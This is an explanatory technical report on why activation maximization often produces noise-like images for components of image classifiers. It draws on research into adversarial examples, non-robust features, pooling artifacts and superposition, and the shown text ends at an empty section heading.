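# Why activation maximization produces adversarial noise for some parts of a neural network

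## What is activation maximization, and what does its failure look like?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying what a part of a trained neural network detects. A researcher starts with an image of random pixels and adjusts the pixels step by step to make that part respond more strongly. The final image should show what the part detects, such as an edge at a certain angle or the texture of fur. For some parts it does, but for many others the result is coloured static that means nothing to a human viewer, even though the part responds to it strongly.

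### The objective and the update

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. An image classifier, for example, takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and outputs a score for each class of object. Each layer of the network computes its numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer, using weights that are set during training and fixed afterwards. A component is any part of the network whose activation can be expressed as one number. It can be a single neuron, a channel (one detector applied at every position in the image, with its activations averaged), the score for a class, or a direction in a layer (a weighted sum of the activations of that layer's neurons).

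Inspecting a trained network's weights does not show how it produces its outputs, and a network can give the right answer on every test image for a bad reason. Knowing what individual components detect lets researchers form hypotheses about how the network works and how it will behave on untested inputs.

The obvious way to study a component is to run many real images through the network and look at those that activate it most, which are called its dataset examples. But if the top image shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the component responds to the bird or the branch, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. A search over all possible images might settle the matter, because nothing in the search favors a branch unless it raises the activation.

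Write f(x) for the component's activation on the input x. The search is for

x* = argmax f(x),

the input at which f is largest. The tool for finding it is the gradient, ∇f(x), a list with one entry for each number in the input. Each entry gives the rate at which f rises when that number goes up slightly. Taken together the entries form a direction, and of all tiny changes of equal size, a change in this direction raises f the most. The search repeats one update:

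x ← x + η∇f(x),

where η sets the size of the step. Training uses the same machinery with the roles swapped. There the images stay fixed and the weights change; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The simplest case is a component in the first layer. Before any nonlinearity, its activation is a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = w·x, so the gradient is w at every point. Without a constraint, the update would keep adding multiples of w, and the activation would grow without limit. If the image's norm ‖x‖ is limited to ρ, the best input is ρw/‖w‖, which is the component's weights rescaled and displayed as an image. Deeper components have no such simple solution because their gradient changes from one image to the next, and following it guarantees a local maximum at best.

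### One run, step by step

*Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020), a tutorial for the programming library Keras, documents a complete run of activation maximization on one channel in a middle layer of ResNet50V2. This network is a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

The run begins with a 180 by 180 pixel image of random values between −0.125 and 0.125, which looks like faintly speckled grey because the network expects values from −1 to 1. The program passes this image through the network and averages the channel's activation over all positions except those at the border. That average is f(x). The program then computes the gradient, which has 97,200 entries (180 × 180 pixels × 3 colours), rescales it to length 1, multiplies it by a step size of 10 and adds it to the image. Each step changes a typical pixel value by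 only about 0.03, but three steps in roughly the same direction add up to a larger change than the initial speckle. The program stops after 30 steps.

The loop doesn't keep the pixels between −1 and 1. It also doesn't check whether f has stopped rising, so it ends before f reaches a true maximum. Before showing the image, the program crops it, shifts its average to mid-grey and resets its contrast, so the displayed image shows the pattern's shape but not its real strength. For the first 64 channels of this layer, the run produces patterns that fchollet describes as texture filters.

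### Three outcomes

Researchers hope for a recognizable pattern, such as those textures. The pattern can be a set of parallel stripes rather than an object, as long as a person can say what it is and then check whether real images with such stripes also activate the component.

The second outcome is high-frequency noise, in which values jump from each pixel to the next instead of varying gradually over larger shapes. Nguyen and colleagues' survey shows an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Starting from a random image, gradient ascent reaches one that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like static to a person. The optimization succeeded, since the activation is high, but the image doesn't explain what the output responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports the same result for neurons inside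 a network, even with a carefully tuned step size. Long runs tend to bring out some of what the neuron detects, though noise still dominates the picture, so the boundary between the first and second outcomes is not sharp.

The third outcome is a blur. *Understanding RL Vision* examines a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Beyond the first layer, activation maximization gave only "featureless clouds of color", although the same method worked on an ImageNet classifier. The network's components still detect features of the game. In one of the blurred layers, dataset examples for directions that combined several channels showed coins, buzzsaws and the ends of platforms.

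These failures also occur in newer networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes noisy artifacts as the common result of optimizing pixels directly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports them for directions that represent concepts such as "car" or "horse". *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of diffusion models that generate images, lists high-frequency noise among the failures its method must suppress. It maximizes both raw channels and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

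### From digit strokes to fooling images

Activation maximization looked easy at first. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and tested it on two kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. They started from uniform noise and followed the gradient, rescaling the image after each step to the average size of a real example, until the activation stopped rising by much. They ran nine random starts for each unit, and most led to roughly the same prominent pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them because a third-layer unit is a highly irregular function of its input. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or such units have something close to a single peak. The networks and images were small, and the digit results came from training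 without labels, so the finding was weak evidence for how the method would behave on large classifiers.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximization to a classifier trained on ImageNet. They maximized a class's score minus a penalty on large pixel values, and the resulting pictures showed several aspects of the object at once. A classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the total for all classes. A search can therefore raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of other classes. To avoid this, Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw score, and they found that maximizing the probability gave less distinct images.

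A year later, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that a search could go badly wrong. It presented "fooling images", which people cannot recognize but a classifier assigns to a familiar class with near certainty. One method for producing them was gradient ascent on the softmax probability, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and stopping when the probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable.

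Their other method was an evolutionary algorithm, which used no gradients. It mutated a population of images and kept whichever scored highest for each class. On a digit classifier, it reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. ImageNet was harder when the algorithm mutated pixels one by one. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. A version that could draw only regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7% for real photographs that the network classified correctly. Methods other than gradient ascent can therefore also produce unrecognizable images with high scores.

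The confidences are softmax probabilities, so they do not show that the class's raw score was unusually high. A person who knew the label could often find some feature of the class in the evolved image. The one for "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. Chollet (2016), in *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, found similar results in a simple demonstration. A classifier labeled one image a sea snake with 99.9% confidence, though it did not look like one. A "magpie" image resembled the bird only in local texture, with feathers and perhaps a beak.

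By then researchers were trying to make the images easier to interpret. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new constraints on the image because earlier versions of the method had given less recognizable results, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) brought the various constraints together. "Feature visualization" has since become a common name for the method. This report uses the term for the image that activation maximization produces, interpreted as a picture of what the component detects.

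### The same procedure with a different start

*Feature Visualization* describes the noise as closely related to adversarial examples, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified photograph and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labeled every image in one set of these altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on that scale, too little for a person to notice.

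*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) similarly defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted perturbation of a real one, on which the model gives a wrong output. A neuron in the middle of a network has no right or wrong output, so a broader definition is more useful here. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that greatly alters what the network computes.

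Getting from activation maximization to an adversarial example takes two modifications. Start from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and after every step bring the image back within a distance ε of the photograph:

x ← Π(x + η∇f(x)),

where Π replaces any image that has strayed too far with the nearest one that satisfies ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. For f, take the score of the wrong class, or the loss, the number that measures how badly the network does on the correct label. One step can be enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, this made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

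A noisy visualization that began from random pixels is not strictly an adversarial example, because there is no natural image that it stays close to. The two are produced by similar procedures, though, and sometimes the resemblance is closer. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximized components in the layer just before the output of a standard network, starting from photographs as well as from noise. Although they set no limit on how much the image could change, the activation rose while the image often still looked like its starting point.

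### Adversarial training

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding their evolved images to the training data as an extra class and retraining. For ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The method failed for digits, where evolution still found new images that the network labelled with high confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

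Adversarial training builds the search into every step of learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ to each image, within the budget ε, that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. The program runs several steps of projected gradient ascent on each image in a batch, updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats this with the next batch, so the attack always targets the current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had used an earlier method that needed less computation.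 It minimized the average of the loss on the original images and the loss on images altered by their one-step attack, and it cut the error rate on such altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

A robust model's outputs change little under perturbations within a set budget, so any claim of robustness has to state that budget. Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel separately, while Engstrom and colleagues limited the total length of δ. The protection is also incomplete. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. Gradient steps only approximate the inner maximum, so the search may also have missed a worse perturbation.

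Adversarial training was devised as a defence, and its objective includes no term for visualization. Yet Engstrom and colleagues found that activation maximization produced recognizable patterns on networks trained this way, even with no constraint on the image.

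## Why does gradient ascent find noise instead of a recognizable pattern?

An image has so many pixels that invisible changes to each one can add up to a large change in a component's activation. Gradient ascent makes changes of this kind, so it can raise the activation without producing a recognizable pattern. Researchers disagree more about why the result looks like static. Some argue that networks learn to use faint patterns that help classify real photographs. Others attribute much of the static to the network's architecture, or to training that barely constrains how the network responds to unnatural images.

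### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear unit, whose activation is the weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the activation by w·δ. If no input may change by more than ε, the activation rises most when every input with a positive weight increases by ε and every input with a negative weight decreases by ε. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the total rise is εmn. How visible the perturbation is depends mainly on ε, but the rise in activation also grows with n.

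A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A shift of 2/255 in any of them is two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale, too little to see. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every value by that amount in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by 2/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 11.8. If the signs of the shifts are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the activation typically moves by only about 0.03. This is smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of inputs.

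An ordinary photograph also changes such a unit's activation only a little. If the photograph's pixel values typically lie 0.25 away from mid-grey and are unrelated to the weights, the activation differs by about 1 from its value for a plain grey image. The invisible shift therefore changes the activation about twelve times as much as everything visible in the photograph does.

The cancellation also explains why training a network on random noise gives it little protection against a deliberate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with added random noise of the same maximum size as their one-step attack. The attack still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for the two kinds of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

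Many deep networks are piecewise linear, because the most common nonlinearity, the ReLU, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are linear enough for the same arithmetic to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict version of this claim, that a photograph and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same linear piece. It found that they lie on different pieces and that the attack direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does, which refutes the strict version. But the network's output can still rise overall along a path where the slope changes many times, and the success of one-step attacks suggests that it often does.

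The argument has a bigger gap for visualization because it doesn't explain why training produces noisy gradients. If the weights of a linear unit formed a smooth picture of a bell pepper, small changes would still add up, and the best image would be a bell pepper. The best image is static only if the weights themselves jump from pixel to pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something like this in a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, yet the perturbation didn't look related to 3s and 7s.

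### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the unreadable patterns carry real information about the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

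E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0.

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ ∈ Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the prediction. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the attacker's budget. Standard training doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because any feature that correlates with the label lowers the loss.

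The definitions do not say what non-robust features look like. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked this out for linear features. Suppose that f measures an image along some direction in pixel space, and that σ is the standard deviation of the data along that direction. If the attacker can make a perturbation of total length ε, the feature's robust usefulness is

E[y·f(x)] − ε/σ.

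The first term cannot exceed 1, so every direction in which the data vary by less than ε is non-robust. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so photographs vary little along patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. When Goh split photographs of trucks and frogs into such directions, the high-frequency ones were less robust. Each was also less useful on its own, but combining many of them made a useful, non-robust feature that would look like noise to a person.

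### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether non-robust features help on real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and added a small adversarial perturbation that caused a standard network to assign the photograph to that class. They then labelled the altered photograph with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "deer".

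They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, this training should not have helped the new network recognize real deer.

In one version of the experiment, the target class was random, so the visible content of a picture gave almost no information about its label. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so every cat was labelled a deer. This made the visible content misleading, because a network that relied on it would call real cats deer on the test. The accuracies on correctly labelled test photographs were as follows.

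| Training images | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. The network learned a good deal about real photographs from the perturbations, even though the visible content was misleading.

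The random-target result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perturbation can also slightly strengthen visible features. Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR10 with random targets, so robust features explain part of that result. It reached only 6.81% with fixed targets, which is below chance, so robust features do not explain the fixed-target result.

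Later replications support the main finding. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target design to medical images and finds such features there too.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is closer to feature visualization. They started from one photograph and adjusted its pixels until the activations in a standard network's last hidden layer matched those for a second, unrelated photograph. The resulting image still tended to look like the first photograph. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and gave each image the label of its second photograph. A network trained on these images classified 81.5% of real test images correctly. The images contained much of what the layer detects, in a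 form people could not see.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) gives a small mathematical model of why a classifier would rely on such patterns. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

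With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, which makes it a more accurate predictor than the strong feature.

The average is also fragile. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same change would hardly affect the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for these data. When p = 0.95, any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

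Activation maximization on the averaging classifier follows a gradient that is 0 for the strong feature and 1/10,000 for each weak one, so it changes ten thousand barely informative values and leaves the one highly informative value alone. The most accurate classifier for these data does use the strong feature. It weights that feature by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), about 2.94, and each weak feature by 2η, or 0.06. Activation maximization then changes the strong feature more than any single weak one, but the weak features together still produce about 81% of the rise in the score.

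Ilyas and colleagues analyse the gradient's direction in a related model. The two classes are clouds of points with opposite averages, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the points spread around each average. The best classifier's gradient is Σ⁻¹μ, so it gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little.

Suppose measurement A averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while measurement B averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both separate the classes equally well. The classes differ 20 times as much in A, but the classifier's gradient is 1 for A and 20 for B. A step of length 1 along the gradient, starting midway between the classes, barely changes A and moves B to about 1, which is 20 times its average in the target class. The classifier's score rises steeply, but the new point looks nothing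 like a member of that class. In photographs, fine alternating patterns behave like B.

### Strides and pooling

None of this requires a convolutional network, but most of the networks in these studies are convolutional, and convolution adds its own pattern to the gradient. A convolution slides a small window of weights across the image. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time (a stride of two), neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel. Every second pixel then belongs to two windows, and the pixels in between belong to one. With equal weights, the gradient along a row is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions, each pixel belongs to one, two or four windows, which produces a checkerboard unrelated to what the network learned from its training images.

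*Feature Visualization* says that strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of the cause of noisy visualizations, but that the noise was not fully understood. Similar patterns appear in images generated by networks that enlarge them using the reverse of strided convolution. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* explains that stacked layers of this kind can cancel each other's patterns, but often compound them and create artefacts at several scales.

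Pooling shrinks a layer by summarizing small blocks of values. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, so the whole gradient goes to that value's position. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly across the block. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found more high-frequency power in the gradient with max pooling than with average pooling. In a ResNet, high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step, and the gradients changed markedly when average pooling replaced max pooling. The experiment concerned attribution, which uses gradients to show which pixels of an image mattered to a network's output, but activation maximization follows the same kind of gradient.

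*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still cites this finding, giving pooling as the likely reason gradient-based attribution works poorly on convolutional networks. But pooling cannot be the only source of high frequencies, because *DAVE* (2026) has to filter them out of attributions for vision transformers, which usually have no max pooling between layers. These transformers do start by cutting the image into patches, which amounts to a convolution with a large stride.

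Differentiation adds a further distortion. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that it amplifies a function's rapid variations. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with a tiny ripple. Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), so the ripple dominates the gradient even though it never changes f by more than 0.01. A search could go badly astray on such a function, but it would gain almost nothing from the ripple, so this effect cannot explain why noisy images reach very high activations.

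A network's architecture can thus add noise to a visualization, but noise can also arise without strides or pooling. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s had neither, and its best perturbation was still unreadable. A checkerboard also carries no information about deer, so it cannot explain what networks learned from the mislabelled images.

### Behaviour away from the training data

Activation maximization also produces inputs unlike those the network saw in training. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a classifier to a "Potemkin village" that works well on natural data but fails on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) points out that without constraints on the image, the search can range over the whole image space. It therefore easily reaches such improbable inputs.

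A linear unit with two inputs shows how gradient ascent can find noise. Suppose the inputs are neighbouring pixels that are equal in every training image. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (50, −49) then give the same output on all the training data. With the first weights, gradient ascent brightens both pixels equally. With the second, it brightens one and darkens the other, which across a whole image would look like static.

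Training by gradient descent would never correct the second unit. Each update to the weights is a multiple of a training image, so it changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random initial value. The effect is less extreme in practice, because real pixels are only approximately equal to their neighbours and many training methods shrink the weights. Still, randomness from initialization is most likely to remain in the directions along which photographs vary least, and non-robust features lie in those directions too. It is therefore impossible to tell from the appearance of a noisy visualization alone whether the noise is a useful pattern or is left over from initialization.

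### Bugs or features?

In August 2019, the journal Distill published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, along with the team's replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commenters, Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had each reproduced the mislabelled-image results, and that the dispute was about how to interpret them.

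*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes the gradient as the sum of a part that points towards other natural images and carries features of the target class, and a random part that points away from natural images. A normal attack follows both. To isolate the random part, Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, kept giving the correct answer.

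These perturbations caused the intended error in their target network 98.6% of the time, but caused the same error in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations of the same size. Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new perturbations. The resulting network classified only 2.5% of real test images correctly and gave the shifted label on 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible content, not from the perturbations. Adversarial examples can therefore be bugs, meaning accidents of one network's weights.

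Nakkiran's results with ordinary perturbations also complicate the claim that networks prefer non-robust features when these conflict with robust ones. When the total length of the perturbation was limited, the new network gave the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3%. When the change to each pixel was limited instead, it gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4%.

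Bugs can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish all-black from all-white images with a little pixel noise, a task that a simple linear classifier can solve very robustly, but 10% of the training labels were wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. Once it had memorized the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image, even though black and white pixels differ by 2.

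Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned the mislabelled-image experiment on different grounds. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR10, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong. A new network trained only on those photographs, unperturbed and labelled with the first network's wrong predictions, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. On this view, the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and the second network partly copies the first.

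In their replies, collected in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), Ilyas and colleagues accept much of this. They say that they never meant to rule out bugs, and they promised to revise their article to make this explicit. They claim that fixing the bugs would still leave a vulnerability that comes from useful features. They answer Wallace that copying can only help if the first network's features work on real photographs, as when a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs labels a horse on grass "frog". Nakkiran's perturbed images also had labels that matched the first network's predictions, but they taught the second network almost nothing about the real classes.

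Goh pointed out that the definition of a non-robust feature includes mixtures of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one, even though the useful part isn't fragile. The reply concedes this but notes that such mixtures could not have produced the fixed-target result. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

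Crawford and colleagues later measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and checked how far the perturbation moved the copies' average output. They scaled the result so that 1 matches the difference between real photographs from the two classes involved. A value near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network.

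On CIFAR10, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255, and 0.2% at 8/255. Tiny perturbations are enough to exploit bugs, but attacks with a slightly larger budget mostly exploit patterns that the copies also use.

The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to manipulate shared features stayed at an average length of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

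One limitation for visualization is that the copies have the same strides and pooling as the original, so a pattern that comes from the layout might affect them all and be counted as a feature. Ilyas and colleagues partially checked this by training five different architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. All five learned something about real photographs, and those that learned most were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

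A pattern can also be useful for prediction without being one that people would want a network to use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that non-robust features predict labels on new data, but calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. It also cites an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were right well above chance, so some of these patterns may be less foreign to people than they look.

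### What each explanation predicts for a visualization

The explanations are compatible, and a single noisy image could owe something to each. They do make different predictions about what would happen if a researcher visualized a class output, retrained or rebuilt the network, and tried again. (Hidden neurons are harder to compare because a retrained network need not contain a matching one.)

| Source of the noise | Effect of the image on a retrained copy | Effect of gentler pooling and strides | What smoothing the image removes |
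|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Strongly activates the same class | Noise remains | Patterns the network uses on photographs |
| Strides and pooling | Little effect on the class; new searches show the same grid | Noise weakens | Marks of the layout |
| Unconstrained behaviour | Little effect; new searches give different noise | Noise remains | Accidents of one set of weights |

The measurements on photographs suggest that non-robust features should cause much of the noise in visualizations. In the Keras run described earlier, one step changed a typical pixel by the equivalent of about 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two steps in the same direction reach 8/255, the maximum change at which Crawford and colleagues found almost no bugs. But their attacks started from small photographs and stayed close to them. A search that starts from random pixels stays far from any photograph, where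 training constrains the network least, so accidents of the weights may matter much more.

The source of the noise affects how to interpret visualizations made with constraints that suppress it. Ilyas and colleagues warn that making visualizations look more natural in this way hides patterns that are meaningful to the network. But if most of the noise comes from strides and pooling, the constraints mainly remove artifacts that don't show what the network detects. A researcher could test this by adding the removed noise to photographs and running them through a network with a different architecture. If that network's predictions shift towards the visualized class, the constraints have removed part of what the first network detects.

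## Does the noise come from features that share neurons?

Some of the noise probably comes from features that share neurons, but nobody has measured how much in an ordinary image classifier. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, their representations overlap, and activation maximization can then activate one feature by slightly activating many unrelated ones. In small artificial networks, this overlap is enough to cause adversarial examples. The evidence from image classifiers is indirect, and one theory predicts the same kind of noise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

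### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that the network represents as a direction in a layer. This differs from the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which covers any function that turns an image into a number. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum

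h = Σ aᵢvᵢ.

A later component can read off feature j by computing the weighted sum vⱼ·h.

A layer with n neurons has n dimensions, so at most n directions can be at right angles to each other. But if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses this extra room to represent more features than the layer has dimensions. This works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

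Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

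In the pentagon, each direction overlaps its two neighbours by 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) and the other two by −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their readings are 0.19 each, while the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.62. The same subtraction then leaves only feature 2. With each feature present 10% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8% of inputs, so such errors add little to the training loss.

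### How small overlaps add up

The general formula for the reading of feature j, when every direction has length 1, is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The first term is the feature's real strength and the second is interference. If an attacker raises each other feature i by δᵢ, the reading of feature j rises by Σδᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the overlap vⱼ·vᵢ, even though feature j has not changed.

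Suppose that 400 other features each overlap the target by 0.05, and the network subtracts 0.3 from the target's reading to filter out interference. A typical photograph contains five of these features at strength 1. They add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the reading, which the filter removes. An attacker instead raises all 400 features by 0.05 each. This adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading, as much as if the target were fully present. After the filter subtracts 0.3, 0.7 remains.

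Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels. Whether the attack is small depends on the measure. No feature changes by more than a twentieth of its normal strength, but the total length of the change is √(400 × 0.05²) = 1, the same as for switching on the target directly. Interference therefore gives the attacker a large advantage when the change to each feature is limited, and a smaller one when the total length is limited.

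Activation maximization follows the gradient of the reading, which has an entry of 1 for the target and εᵢ for each other feature, so each step raises both the target and the features that overlap it. If M directions of length 1 are spread evenly over n dimensions, the squares of these entries add up to M/n. The target contributes 1 to that sum, so its share of the rise in the reading is n/M. In the pentagon, the target produces 40% of the rise and the other four features produce 60%. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the other features produce 80%.

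The sums assume that features combine by addition, which may not always hold. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found two vectors in common language models that each steered the model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards a third, unrelated one. The sums are exact in the toy networks below, but only approximate in larger ones.

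### Why the input looks like noise

An image made this way contains faint traces of hundreds of patterns, perhaps a bit of wheel rim, some fur and the edge of a letter. These patterns have nothing in common except that their directions happen to overlap the target's. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) give this explanation for how adversarial perturbations look.

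One layer of interference may not be enough to hide the target. In the example with 400 features, the target accounts for half the rise, so if all the patterns are equally strong as images, a person might still see the target's pattern among the others. But Gorton and Lewis point out that the effect compounds. The search activates features in one layer through interference in the layer before. As a rough guide, if half the rise came through the intended features at each of four layers, only a sixteenth would come through them all the way from the image.

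This account explains why the image has little to do with the target but, like the arithmetic for pixels, it doesn't explain why the image looks like static. The static would still have to come from fragile high-frequency patterns, strides and pooling, or directions that training left unconstrained.

### Finding the features with a sparse autoencoder

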